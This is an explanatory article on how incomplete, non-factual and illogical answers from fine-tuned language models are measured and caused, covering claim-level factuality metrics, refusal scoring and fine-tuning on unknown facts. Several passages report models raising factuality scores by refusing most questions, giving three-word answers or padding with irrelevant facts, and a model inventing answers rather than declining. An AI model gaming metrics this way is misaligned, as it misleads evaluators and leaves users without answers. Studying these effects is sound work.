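# Incomplete, non-factual and illogical answers from fine-tuned language models: how the three failures are measured and what causes them

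## What are incomplete, non-factual and illogical answers?

Incomplete, non-factual and illogical answers are three ways a language model can fail a question that calls for several facts. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model explaining a disease may leave out half of the explanation, state something false, or give the right facts in an order that doesn't make sense. *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) traces all three failures to the way developers usually teach a model to answer questions.

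### How a model learns to answer

Training starts with pre-training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Most of a model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can produce from its weights without a search engine or supplied documents, comes from this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of open models. The developers pre-trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training the large reasoning model took roughly 56 days, including about 47 for pre-training and two follow-up stages on more specialised text.

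The result is a base model, and a base model is a poor respondent. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, it may simply carry on with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy; the example comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this habit. Developers collect questions with example answers and train the model further to reproduce those answers token by token. For a question $q$ and an example answer $a$, training minimises this loss:

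$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_j \mid a_{<j}, q)$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th token of the example answer and $a_{<j}$ is the tokens before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pre-training uses the same formula, but in SFT the question's tokens usually don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to predict only the answers.

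The loss formula does not mark which tokens carry facts. If the example answer dates a treaty to 1648 and the model gives 1658 a higher probability, the penalty falls on only a token or two, and it may be no larger than the penalty for giving "but" a higher probability where the example has "however". The loss also has no term for truth, so a false example answer trains the model the same way as a true one.

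Most current models are trained further after SFT. Ettinger and colleagues follow it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model itself produces. A fault in a finished assistant may therefore not come from SFT. The ordinary fine-tuned models that Lyu and colleagues examined had simpler training. They are Meta's Llama 2 base models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, further trained only by SFT on 4,000 question-answer pairs, either general or medical. The textbook suggests around a million prompts to make an SFT model an excellent starting point for later training, so these models are small adaptations to one kind of question and quite different from a commercial assistant.

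### Why long answers are hard to grade

Some factual questions are easy to grade because they have a single unambiguous answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", to which the answer is Oasis, and its test uses only questions of this kind. A knowledge-intensive question, such as why people go bald on top but not at the sides, is harder to grade. The answer needs several facts and usually a paragraph, many different paragraphs would be acceptable, and a bad one can be partly right.

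Most evaluations of long answers have relied on comparing their wording with a reference answer, according to *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025). This method is unreliable because it can give a good answer a low score for using different words and a high score to an answer that matches the reference except for one wrong date.

Human experts also find it hard to judge answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, but still often disagreed. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute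 the disagreement to experts weighing the qualities of an answer differently, not to careless grading. A single verdict on overall quality hides these differences, which is the main argument for scoring completeness, truth and clarity separately.

### Atomic claims

Scoring the failures separately requires a unit to count, and a sentence is too large. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, a model with further training after SFT, to write short biographies. Its sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it does not. They therefore split each answer into atomic facts, each "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". "Atomic claim" is a safer name, since many of these statements are false. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines the unit in nearly the same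 words.

The way an answer is split into claims affects how heavily each error counts. The instructions that Lyu and colleagues borrowed from Min and colleagues include an example in which one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of these are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and that he held that role on that mission in 1969. An error about his job would therefore count three times, while an error about the year would count only once. Min and colleagues also assume that every claim matters equally, so a trivial detail in a medical answer counts as much as the diagnosis. Software does the splitting fairly well. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, split the answers, checked 50 cases by hand, and found three in which some claims needed further splitting or merging.

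### The three definitions, on one example

Lyu and colleagues say an answer has completeness if it provides "comprehensive and sufficient knowledge" for the question, factuality if that knowledge is factually correct, and logicality if the knowledge is "logically structured". An incomplete, non-factual or illogical answer lacks the corresponding quality.

Take the question "Why does scurvy make the gums bleed, and what cures it?" and an answer made of five atomic claims:

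1. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C.
2. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen.
3. Collagen holds the tissue of the gums together.
4. Gums that lack collagen bleed easily.
5. Vitamin C cures scurvy.

One change at a time spoils it in each of the three ways.

| Version | Change | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Delete claims 3 and 5 | Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen. Gums that lack collagen bleed easily. |
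| Non-factual | Falsify claim 5 | Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen. Collagen holds the tissue of the gums together. Gums that lack collagen bleed easily. Antibiotics cure scurvy. |
| Illogical | Shuffle all five claims | Gums that lack collagen bleed easily. Vitamin C cures scurvy. Collagen holds the tissue of the gums together. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen. |

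The incomplete answer is true and readable but ignores half of the question. The non-factual answer is well organised but would lead a patient to the wrong medicine. The illogical answer includes every claim it needs, all of them true, but leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. A grader who only checked claims against a list would give it full marks. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises most factuality scores on these grounds, because a flat list of separate fact-checks cannot express order or grouping.

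Lyu and colleagues created deliberately flawed answers in the same way, but more crudely, to use as training data. They deleted half of the claims at random, made every claim false (in one example, apple trees grow only in Antarctica), or shuffled the order of all the claims.

The classes overlap more than the table suggests. If the incomplete answer had left out claim 2 instead of claim 3, nothing would connect the vitamin to the collagen, and the answer would also be illogical. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that deleting and falsifying claims can also damage logicality. Shuffling harms only answers whose order matters. For example, one of the questions for which they show their models' answers is "Name different kinds of cheese", and a list of cheeses is equally logical in any order.

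"Logicality" here means order and coherence, but other authors use the word for valid inference, meaning that conclusions follow from what comes before. Lyu and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they told their human raters to look for knowledge that is "logically rigorous and structured", which requires more than a sensible order. The broader phrase "poor logical structure" covers claims in an unhelpful order, claims that contradict each other, and conclusions that do not follow.

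### Where the division came from

This three-part division is modeled largely on work in medicine. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), nine clinicians graded answers to 140 health questions on twelve points, including whether the answer left out something it should have included, contained something it shouldn't have, or showed incorrect reasoning. These three points closely match the three failures, except that Lyu and colleagues look for faulty arrangement rather than faulty reasoning.

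Xu and colleagues reached a similar list by studying how readers choose between long-form answers. Of 50 written justifications from their experts, 36 mentioned factuality, more than any other quality. Completeness decided the choice in 12 cases, twice as often as in a comparable sample from non-expert raters. Ease of understanding decided the most cases for both groups, though Xu and colleagues point out that earlier research on long answers had never evaluated it. Their example of completeness shows that the better answer can still be incomplete in a way that only someone who knows the subject would notice. On the baldness question, an expert preferred the answer that named hormonal and environmental causes to the one with a single theory, but remarked that both had missed a third major cause, genetics.

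Lyu and colleagues also cite *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) for the wording of their definitions. *LLMEval* graded models on accuracy, informativeness, logical coherence, fluency and harmlessness. Accuracy and informativeness best separated good models from bad ones. Logical coherence separated them less, which could mean that models differ less in it or that raters find it harder to see.

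### One cause or several?

Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that all three failures arise because ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model with too little "knowledge awareness". Such a model has trouble identifying the particular facts that a question calls for and telling reliable knowledge from unreliable knowledge in an answer.

The idea is somewhat plausible because the SFT loss rewards imitating example answers and gives no special weight to the facts in them. A model could therefore learn the style of a good answer faster than its content. Lyu and colleagues also cite *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2023), which took everyday reasoning questions from eleven test sets and asked ChatGPT what knowledge each one required. Human annotators compared its lists with the knowledge actually needed. The combined score for precision and coverage ranged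 from 47% on questions about time to 76% on one set of science questions. ChatGPT could usually state the relevant facts when prompted for them, but it was worse at identifying which facts mattered.

That finding only partly supports the hypothesis. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the experiment did not test long answers or their order. ChatGPT had also had further training after SFT. In the same study, ChatGPT and InstructGPT, which both had instruction training, far outscored the original GPT-3, a base model, on nearly every test set, even though only GPT-3 received worked examples. Bian and colleagues conclude that instruction training probably improved the use of knowledge. Fine-tuning may not repair the deficiency, but the comparison gives no reason to think that fine-tuning causes it.

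The rival view is that the three failures have different causes, and clinicians' grades suggest this. The clinicians graded answers from Flan-PaLM, a Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Med-PaLM, the same model after instruction prompt tuning, which learns a prefix for the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Answers with important omissions fell from 47.2% to 15.1%, while answers with inappropriate or incorrect content went from 16.1% to 18.7%. That rise is about four answers in 140, each graded by one clinician, and is too small to support a conclusion. Still, errors did not fall, and if one deficiency caused both failures, a remedy that cut omissions by two-thirds should have reduced errors too. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* offers a simpler explanation: Med-PaLM wrote longer answers, which leave out less and have more room for mistakes. Since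 the weights stayed the same, Flan-PaLM could probably have supplied much of what it omitted.

Factual errors also have at least one proposed cause that has no obvious connection to order. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that new facts in the training answers can disrupt related facts learned in pre-training. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city-like name, was in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. *KaFT*, by Zhong, Ding and colleagues, likewise attributes weak results from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to conflicts between the training data and the model's existing knowledge.

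Incomplete and non-factual answers may share a cause that does not explain illogical ones. The best evidence for this view comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models with training beyond the base stage. They found that the strongest had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. A model that cannot recall a stored fact could omit it from one answer and guess wrongly in another, so a common cause for these two failures is credible. It is much harder to see how the same fault would put known facts in the wrong order, and the hypothesis that all three failures have a single cause has the least support for illogical answers.

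### What the three classes leave out

An answer can be complete, true and well ordered and still be bad. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside social bias and harmful content. They also leave out three ordinary faults: irrelevance, misplaced confidence and needless refusal.

An answer can be complete, factual and logical but still include irrelevant material. If the scurvy answer went on to describe the history of the Royal Navy, it would be just as complete and true, and with a smooth transition it would still be logical. Min and colleagues therefore needed a separate label for irrelevant claims, which made up about 14% of the claims from InstructGPT and about 10% of those from ChatGPT. For the same reason, *MAVIS* (2025) scores relevance separately from completeness, so that a model cannot raise its score by padding its answers.

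An answer can present a claim with too little or too much confidence. "Vitamin C may help with scurvy" is not false, but it understates something certain, and stating a lucky guess as fact is no better. The grading rules in *EmbGen* (2026) typically lower an answer's accuracy by one grade if it says "maybe" or "likely" where the reference answer is definite. Overconfidence does more damage. M., Roy and colleagues (2026) warn in *CLExEval* that fluent, well-structured medical explanations can be convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong. When they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 142 outputs that physicians had confirmed as failures, it approved 47.9% of them.

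A refusal contains nothing false or illogical, so on these three scales it can only be counted as extremely incomplete. This does not distinguish a model that does not know the answer from one that knows it but declines to give it. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests for biographies, and Min and colleagues left those cases out of its score, which presumably raised it. Bian and colleagues instead marked cautious refusals as wrong, and these made up 13 of ChatGPT's 100 answers on one set of questions about social situations. A grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) scores both refusals and partly correct answers as zero.

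## How are factual errors measured?

The usual measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports. The score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies from one model against two sources of evidence, and precision was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia.

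### The standard procedure

A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims. A search tool then looks up each claim in some body of evidence, such as Wikipedia or the web. Next, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) reads the claim beside the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. The last step is to count. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, Min and colleagues define factual precision as

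$$P(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{the evidence supports } a]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's score is the average of $P(y)$ over its answers, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with fifty.

Suppose someone asks a model why scurvy makes the gums bleed and how people found the cure, and the answer splits into ten claims:

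| Claim | What the evidence shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. | Agrees | Supported |
| The body needs vitamin C to make collagen. | Agrees | Supported |
| Collagen holds the tissue of the gums together. | Agrees | Supported |
| Vitamin C cures scurvy. | Agrees | Supported |
| James Lind tested treatments for scurvy in 1747. | Agrees | Supported |
| Lind was a French surgeon. | He was a Scottish surgeon | Contradicted |
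| Lind gave citrus fruit to two sailors. | Agrees | Supported |
| Both of those sailors were under twenty. | Nothing found | Undecided |
| Lind planned the trial as a student. | Nothing found | Undecided |
| The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. | Agrees | Supported |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so factual precision is 70%. Of the other three, the claim about Lind's nationality is false, but the claims about the sailors' ages and Lind's student days could be either invented or true but missed by the search.

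### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues established the method in 2023 with FActScore. They asked each model to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and used Wikipedia as the evidence. Biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. When human annotators checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a test with only short answers can miss many errors.

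SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model runs web searches on each claim and judges the claim from the results. SAFE also rewrites claims with vague references, such as "he", and discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) still uses SAFE's companion test set, LongFact, which has 2,280 prompts for long answers on 38 topics.

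Both methods can check claims that are impossible or unnecessary to verify. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state in enough detail to look it up. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and gives the judge up to ten results.

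Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons. The test put SAFE at some disadvantage because Song and colleagues, to save money, left out its relevance check, which is meant to remove trivial claims. However, they report that this check also removes verifiable claims.

| Method | Claims checked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | All claims in the answer | Wikipedia |
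| SAFE (2024) | Claims that pass a relevance check | Web search |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable claims only | Up to ten Google results per claim |

Researchers have since replaced parts of this procedure, partly because of its cost. Checking 400 GPT-4o answers with the original VeriScore cost $1,038 in commercial model fees. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. FaStFact, also described in *ElementCheck*, skips the search when the judge is already confident about a claim and reads longer stretches of documents for the other claims. *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitting model the question as well as the answer, so the model can turn a bare name into a full claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore as its main metric, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

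### Does an unsupported claim count as false?

Most unsupported claims cannot be shown to be false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of them, contradicted 2.8%, and left 42% undecided. The error rate is therefore 45% if every unsupported claim counts as false, and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with the undecided claims in a single unsupported category.

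A claim may be undecided because it is false or because the search failed to confirm it. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era, which is weak evidence that the claim is false. Claims about cause and effect are especially hard to confirm, because a search snippet seldom states the connection. Low precision on a question that asks for an explanation may therefore be partly due to a weak search.

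Biographies produce more contradictions. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes. Jafari and colleagues found the same difference between topics when they tested six instruction-trained models, four with open weights and two small commercial ones. Unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones for every model and every set of questions, but contradictions were most common in biographies, where a source often states the correct date outright.

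Recent scoring rules differ on whether to treat the two kinds of claim alike. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) labels them separately but fails an answer that contains even one claim of either kind. *Beyond Precision* reports the contradiction rate separately. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* uses a list of facts the answer should contain, subtracting points for each fact the answer contradicts and giving zero for each one it omits. In the scurvy example, counting only the contradicted claim as an error would raise the score from 70% to 90%.

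### Which evidence, and how finely to split?

The gap between 35% and 14% came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model with training beyond SFT. Amatya and colleagues kept the model's claims and the judge the same and changed only the evidence. Web search supported an average of 12.0 claims per biography, while the person's Wikipedia article supported 5.5. The change also moved two models from below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to above it in the ranking. Jafari and colleagues, who also used Wikipedia but tested a different set of people, got 8% for the same Llama model. A precision score therefore means little unless its source of evidence is given, and scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

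Splitting has a smaller effect, but one that is harder to notice. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that two splitting models can give the same text different scores by dividing it into different numbers of claims. If the splitter divides "Lind was a French surgeon" in the scurvy answer into "Lind was French" and "Lind was a surgeon", the second claim is true, and the score rises from 7 out of 10 (70%) to 8 out of 11 (73%).

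Instructions for splitting answers into claims conflict on whether to separate the items in a list. *EvoTrustRAG* has the splitter separate joined items if one could be true and another false. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) has it keep a list together when the same statement applies to every item. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Lind also tested cider, vinegar and beer." Lind tested cider and vinegar but not beer. The first instruction produces two supported claims and one false one, while the second produces a single false claim.

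Song and colleagues' raters found that SAFE's claims overlap, as the eight about Michael Collins do, so one error can be counted several times. Splitting an answer too little can hide an error inside a claim that combines several facts. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a claim that someone "was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which contains both a date and a place. The list of claims can also change between runs with the same instructions. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of the answers.

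### Refusals and one-sentence answers

A refusal makes no claims about the subject, so its share of supported claims is zero divided by zero, and the tester has to choose how to score it. Suppose two models know the same things. On 60 easy questions, 90% of their claims would be supported, and on 40 hard ones, 40% would be. Model A answers all 100 questions, but Model B refuses the hard ones.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
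|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | 70% | 90% |
| Score them as 0% | 70% | 54% |
| Score them as 100% | 70% | 94% |

Model B does far better or far worse than Model A, depending on how refusals are scored. FActScore leaves refusals out, as did Fan and colleagues in 2026. If Min and colleagues had scored refusals as zero, ChatGPT's score would have dropped from 58.3% to 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT, which almost never refused, would have halved. Amatya and colleagues give zero to any answer with no claims. In *EvoTrustRAG*, an answer fails only if it contains a bad claim, so a bare refusal passes.

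Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested a model trained with KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method for reducing factual errors. On 500 short factual questions, the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, while refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of responses. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because it excludes refusals.

Very short answers have a similar advantage. A model that answers the scurvy question with only "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C" has made one claim, which the evidence supports, so its factual precision is 100%. The ten-claim answer explains much more but has a precision of 70%. This also happens in practice. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with FAITH, a method that begins with SFT on short answers and continues with reinforcement learning. The resulting model's biographies averaged three words, yet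 had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 37%.

Longer answers can also have similar scores but very different numbers of claims. Min and colleagues estimated that Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both trained only with SFT after the base stage, had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. They therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. SAFE and VeriScore instead combine precision with an estimate of recall.

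Counting claims does not stop a model from padding its answer with irrelevant facts. When one of Amatya and colleagues' models was asked to write about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. Nearly all of this was true, and the answer received almost the maximum reward for factuality. For the models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general questions.

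### How well do automatic checks agree with people?

Having people check one biography cost Min and colleagues about $4, so nearly all later scores come from software. Their tests show that the software needs evidence to check claims against. Human annotators found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies, but ChatGPT accepted 90% when it judged the claims without looking anything up. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 65%. A smaller model, combined with a second check based on word probabilities, came closest to the human figure, with an estimate of 58.7%.

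An automatic judge can get close to the correct total while mislabeling individual claims. ChatGPT was better than the smaller model at judging single claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that lacked support. The smaller model made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the total. A judge whose mistakes cancel out may be good enough to rank models, but it is unreliable for finding which sentence in an answer is wrong.

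Newer judges tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested VeriScore on 300 claims, which two of its authors labelled independently without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they could compare, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so real precision is probably somewhat higher than VeriScore reports. Both annotators also decided that 24 of the 300 were not actually claims.

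### Error rates of frontier models

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., December 2025) tested 15 commercial models, all with training beyond SFT. One of the four tests asks for a long answer based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim in it, and evasive answers fail. Another asks questions about images, for which human annotators had listed the relevant facts. A third asks short questions that the model must answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. The fourth allows web search. The table converts some of the published scores into failure rates.

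| Model | Document answers that failed | Image answers with a contradiction | Attempted short answers not graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.9% | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | 68.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |

The first two columns count answers, so they are not comparable with factual precision, which counts claims. An answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, has a 67% chance of containing no errors. So a model that fails on a third of the document answers may still get very few individual claims wrong. The short questions are also unusually hard, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five open-weight models had all failed.

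The document test may overstate the failures as well. Cheng and colleagues compared its two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 115 answers, 69 of which the human raters had accepted, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75, 42 of which the raters had accepted. On average, the judges passed about 70% of the answers, compared with 79% for the human raters. Of the 68 answers that the raters had rejected, GPT-5 passed 22 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35.

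Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on short questions but worse on long answers. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the new model had cut errors by 35% on short questions answered from memory and by 55% on those answered with web search. On the document test, however, the failure rate rose from 25.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference larger than the margin of error.

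How refusals are scored also affects these rankings. On the short questions answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined seven times as often, and it got 64.3% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 58.2% for o3. A test called Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, only four of 40 models scored above zero on it. Gemini 3 Pro came first, although when it could not give the right answer, it made up an answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

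These results predate the frontier models of 2026. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* tested 14 models in August 2026 on questions that require long answers, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. That score combines contradictions with missing content, so it cannot be converted into a rate of factual errors.

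## Does fine-tuning itself cause factual errors?

Fine-tuning causes factual errors, though probably only a minority of the ones fine-tuned models make. Supervised fine-tuning causes the most errors when the example answers contain facts that the base model does not know, and training goes on long enough for the model to learn them. The model then starts to get other facts wrong, including some it used to get right. Nearly all the careful measurements of this effect use short questions with a single correct answer. There is less evidence from long answers, and it is harder to interpret because the models that make fewer errors often also refuse to answer more often.

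### How to tell what a model knows

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* ("hallucination" is the usual word for a fluent false statement). They wanted to fine-tune PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on facts it lacked, so they first had to find out which facts those were. They took the facts from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" For each question they used ten prompts, each opening with four solved questions of the same kind. From each prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly by chance. They used the resulting 170 answers to assign the question to one of four categories.

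| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

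"Known" therefore ranges from facts the model always gets right to facts it gets right once in 170 tries. The "unknown" label seems sound, since the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. Both labels depend only on the model's answers, so a fact stored in its weights still counts as unknown if the model cannot recall it.

### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

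Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The test questions covered other facts, so the training data could not supply the answers. A lower score therefore meant that the model had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

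The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't been trained on peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned more of the unknown examples. Models trained on a larger share of unknown examples were less accurate however long they trained, and the gap grew with more epochs.

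That result might mean only that the model had fewer useful examples, rather than that unknown facts do harm, because each unknown example in a training set of fixed size takes the place of a known one. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by removing the unknown examples and training on the rest. When performance peaked, after five to ten epochs, removing them had made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the full set did clearly worse than the one trained only on known examples.

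A simple regression summarises the pattern. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned by a given epoch, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

with accuracy in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. In a training set that is half unknown, learning that half should cost about four points, and the measured fall between the peak and epoch 50 was from 43.0% to 38.8%. The straight line relates accuracy to the unknown facts a model has learned. It does not say that accuracy falls in proportion to the unknown facts in the training file, which a model may never learn if training stops early.

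Even on the highly known test questions, accuracy for a model trained only on unknown examples fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 epochs. The damage also extended to seven relations that appeared nowhere in training. For these, the same regression gave a gain of 3.2 and a loss of 3.0, compared with 7.3 and 8.3 for the relations used in training. Training a model on the location of an obscure place can therefore make it more likely to be wrong about who founded a company.

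Training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for the easiest, "highly known" facts, mostly because the model improved on facts it recalled less reliably. Zhong and colleagues found something similar with medical exam questions. They asked a model each of 10,178 training questions 100 times, with the answer options in ten different orders, and divided the questions into quarters by how often the model was right. The second-easiest quarter made better training data than the easiest for all four models they tried.

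A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on the hardest quarter of the questions, scored between 25% and 29% on every part of the test set, about what guessing among four options would give. A model trained on the easiest quarter scored 98.75% on one of those parts. If the first model had only forgotten individual facts, it should have done worse on some parts than on others. Its uniform score near chance suggests that training had stopped it from using its medical knowledge at all.

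The same questions did far less harm when mixed with the rest of the training data. Ordinary SFT on the full set still raised all four models' average accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 points over their base models. Keeping some of the hardest questions even worked better than dropping them all. KaFT, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, therefore keeps every question but gives the hardest quarter a tenth of the normal weight in the loss and the next quarter half the normal weight. This added another 1.1 to 2.4 points over ordinary SFT.

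The damage from unknown facts also depends on whether the training set includes known facts of the same kind. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a base model some of these facts by further pre-training, kept others back as unknown, and then varied the mix in SFT. When they replaced all the facts of one kind, such as every major, with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. When they replaced only some of them, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as unknown facts came to dominate. When they deleted the remaining known facts of that kind, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. A training set with a low overall percentage of unknown facts can therefore still do severe damage if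 every example on one topic is new to the model.

### Facts the model used to get right

Two years after the original experiment, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it on other models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They left out the middle categories and fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on highly known facts held out of training. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and two larger models showed the same pattern.

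Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the new facts out of training, held-out accuracy did not fall, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop in this experiment.

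They also tried training only some of the model's weights. This type of language model alternates attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research associates the feed-forward layers with stored facts.

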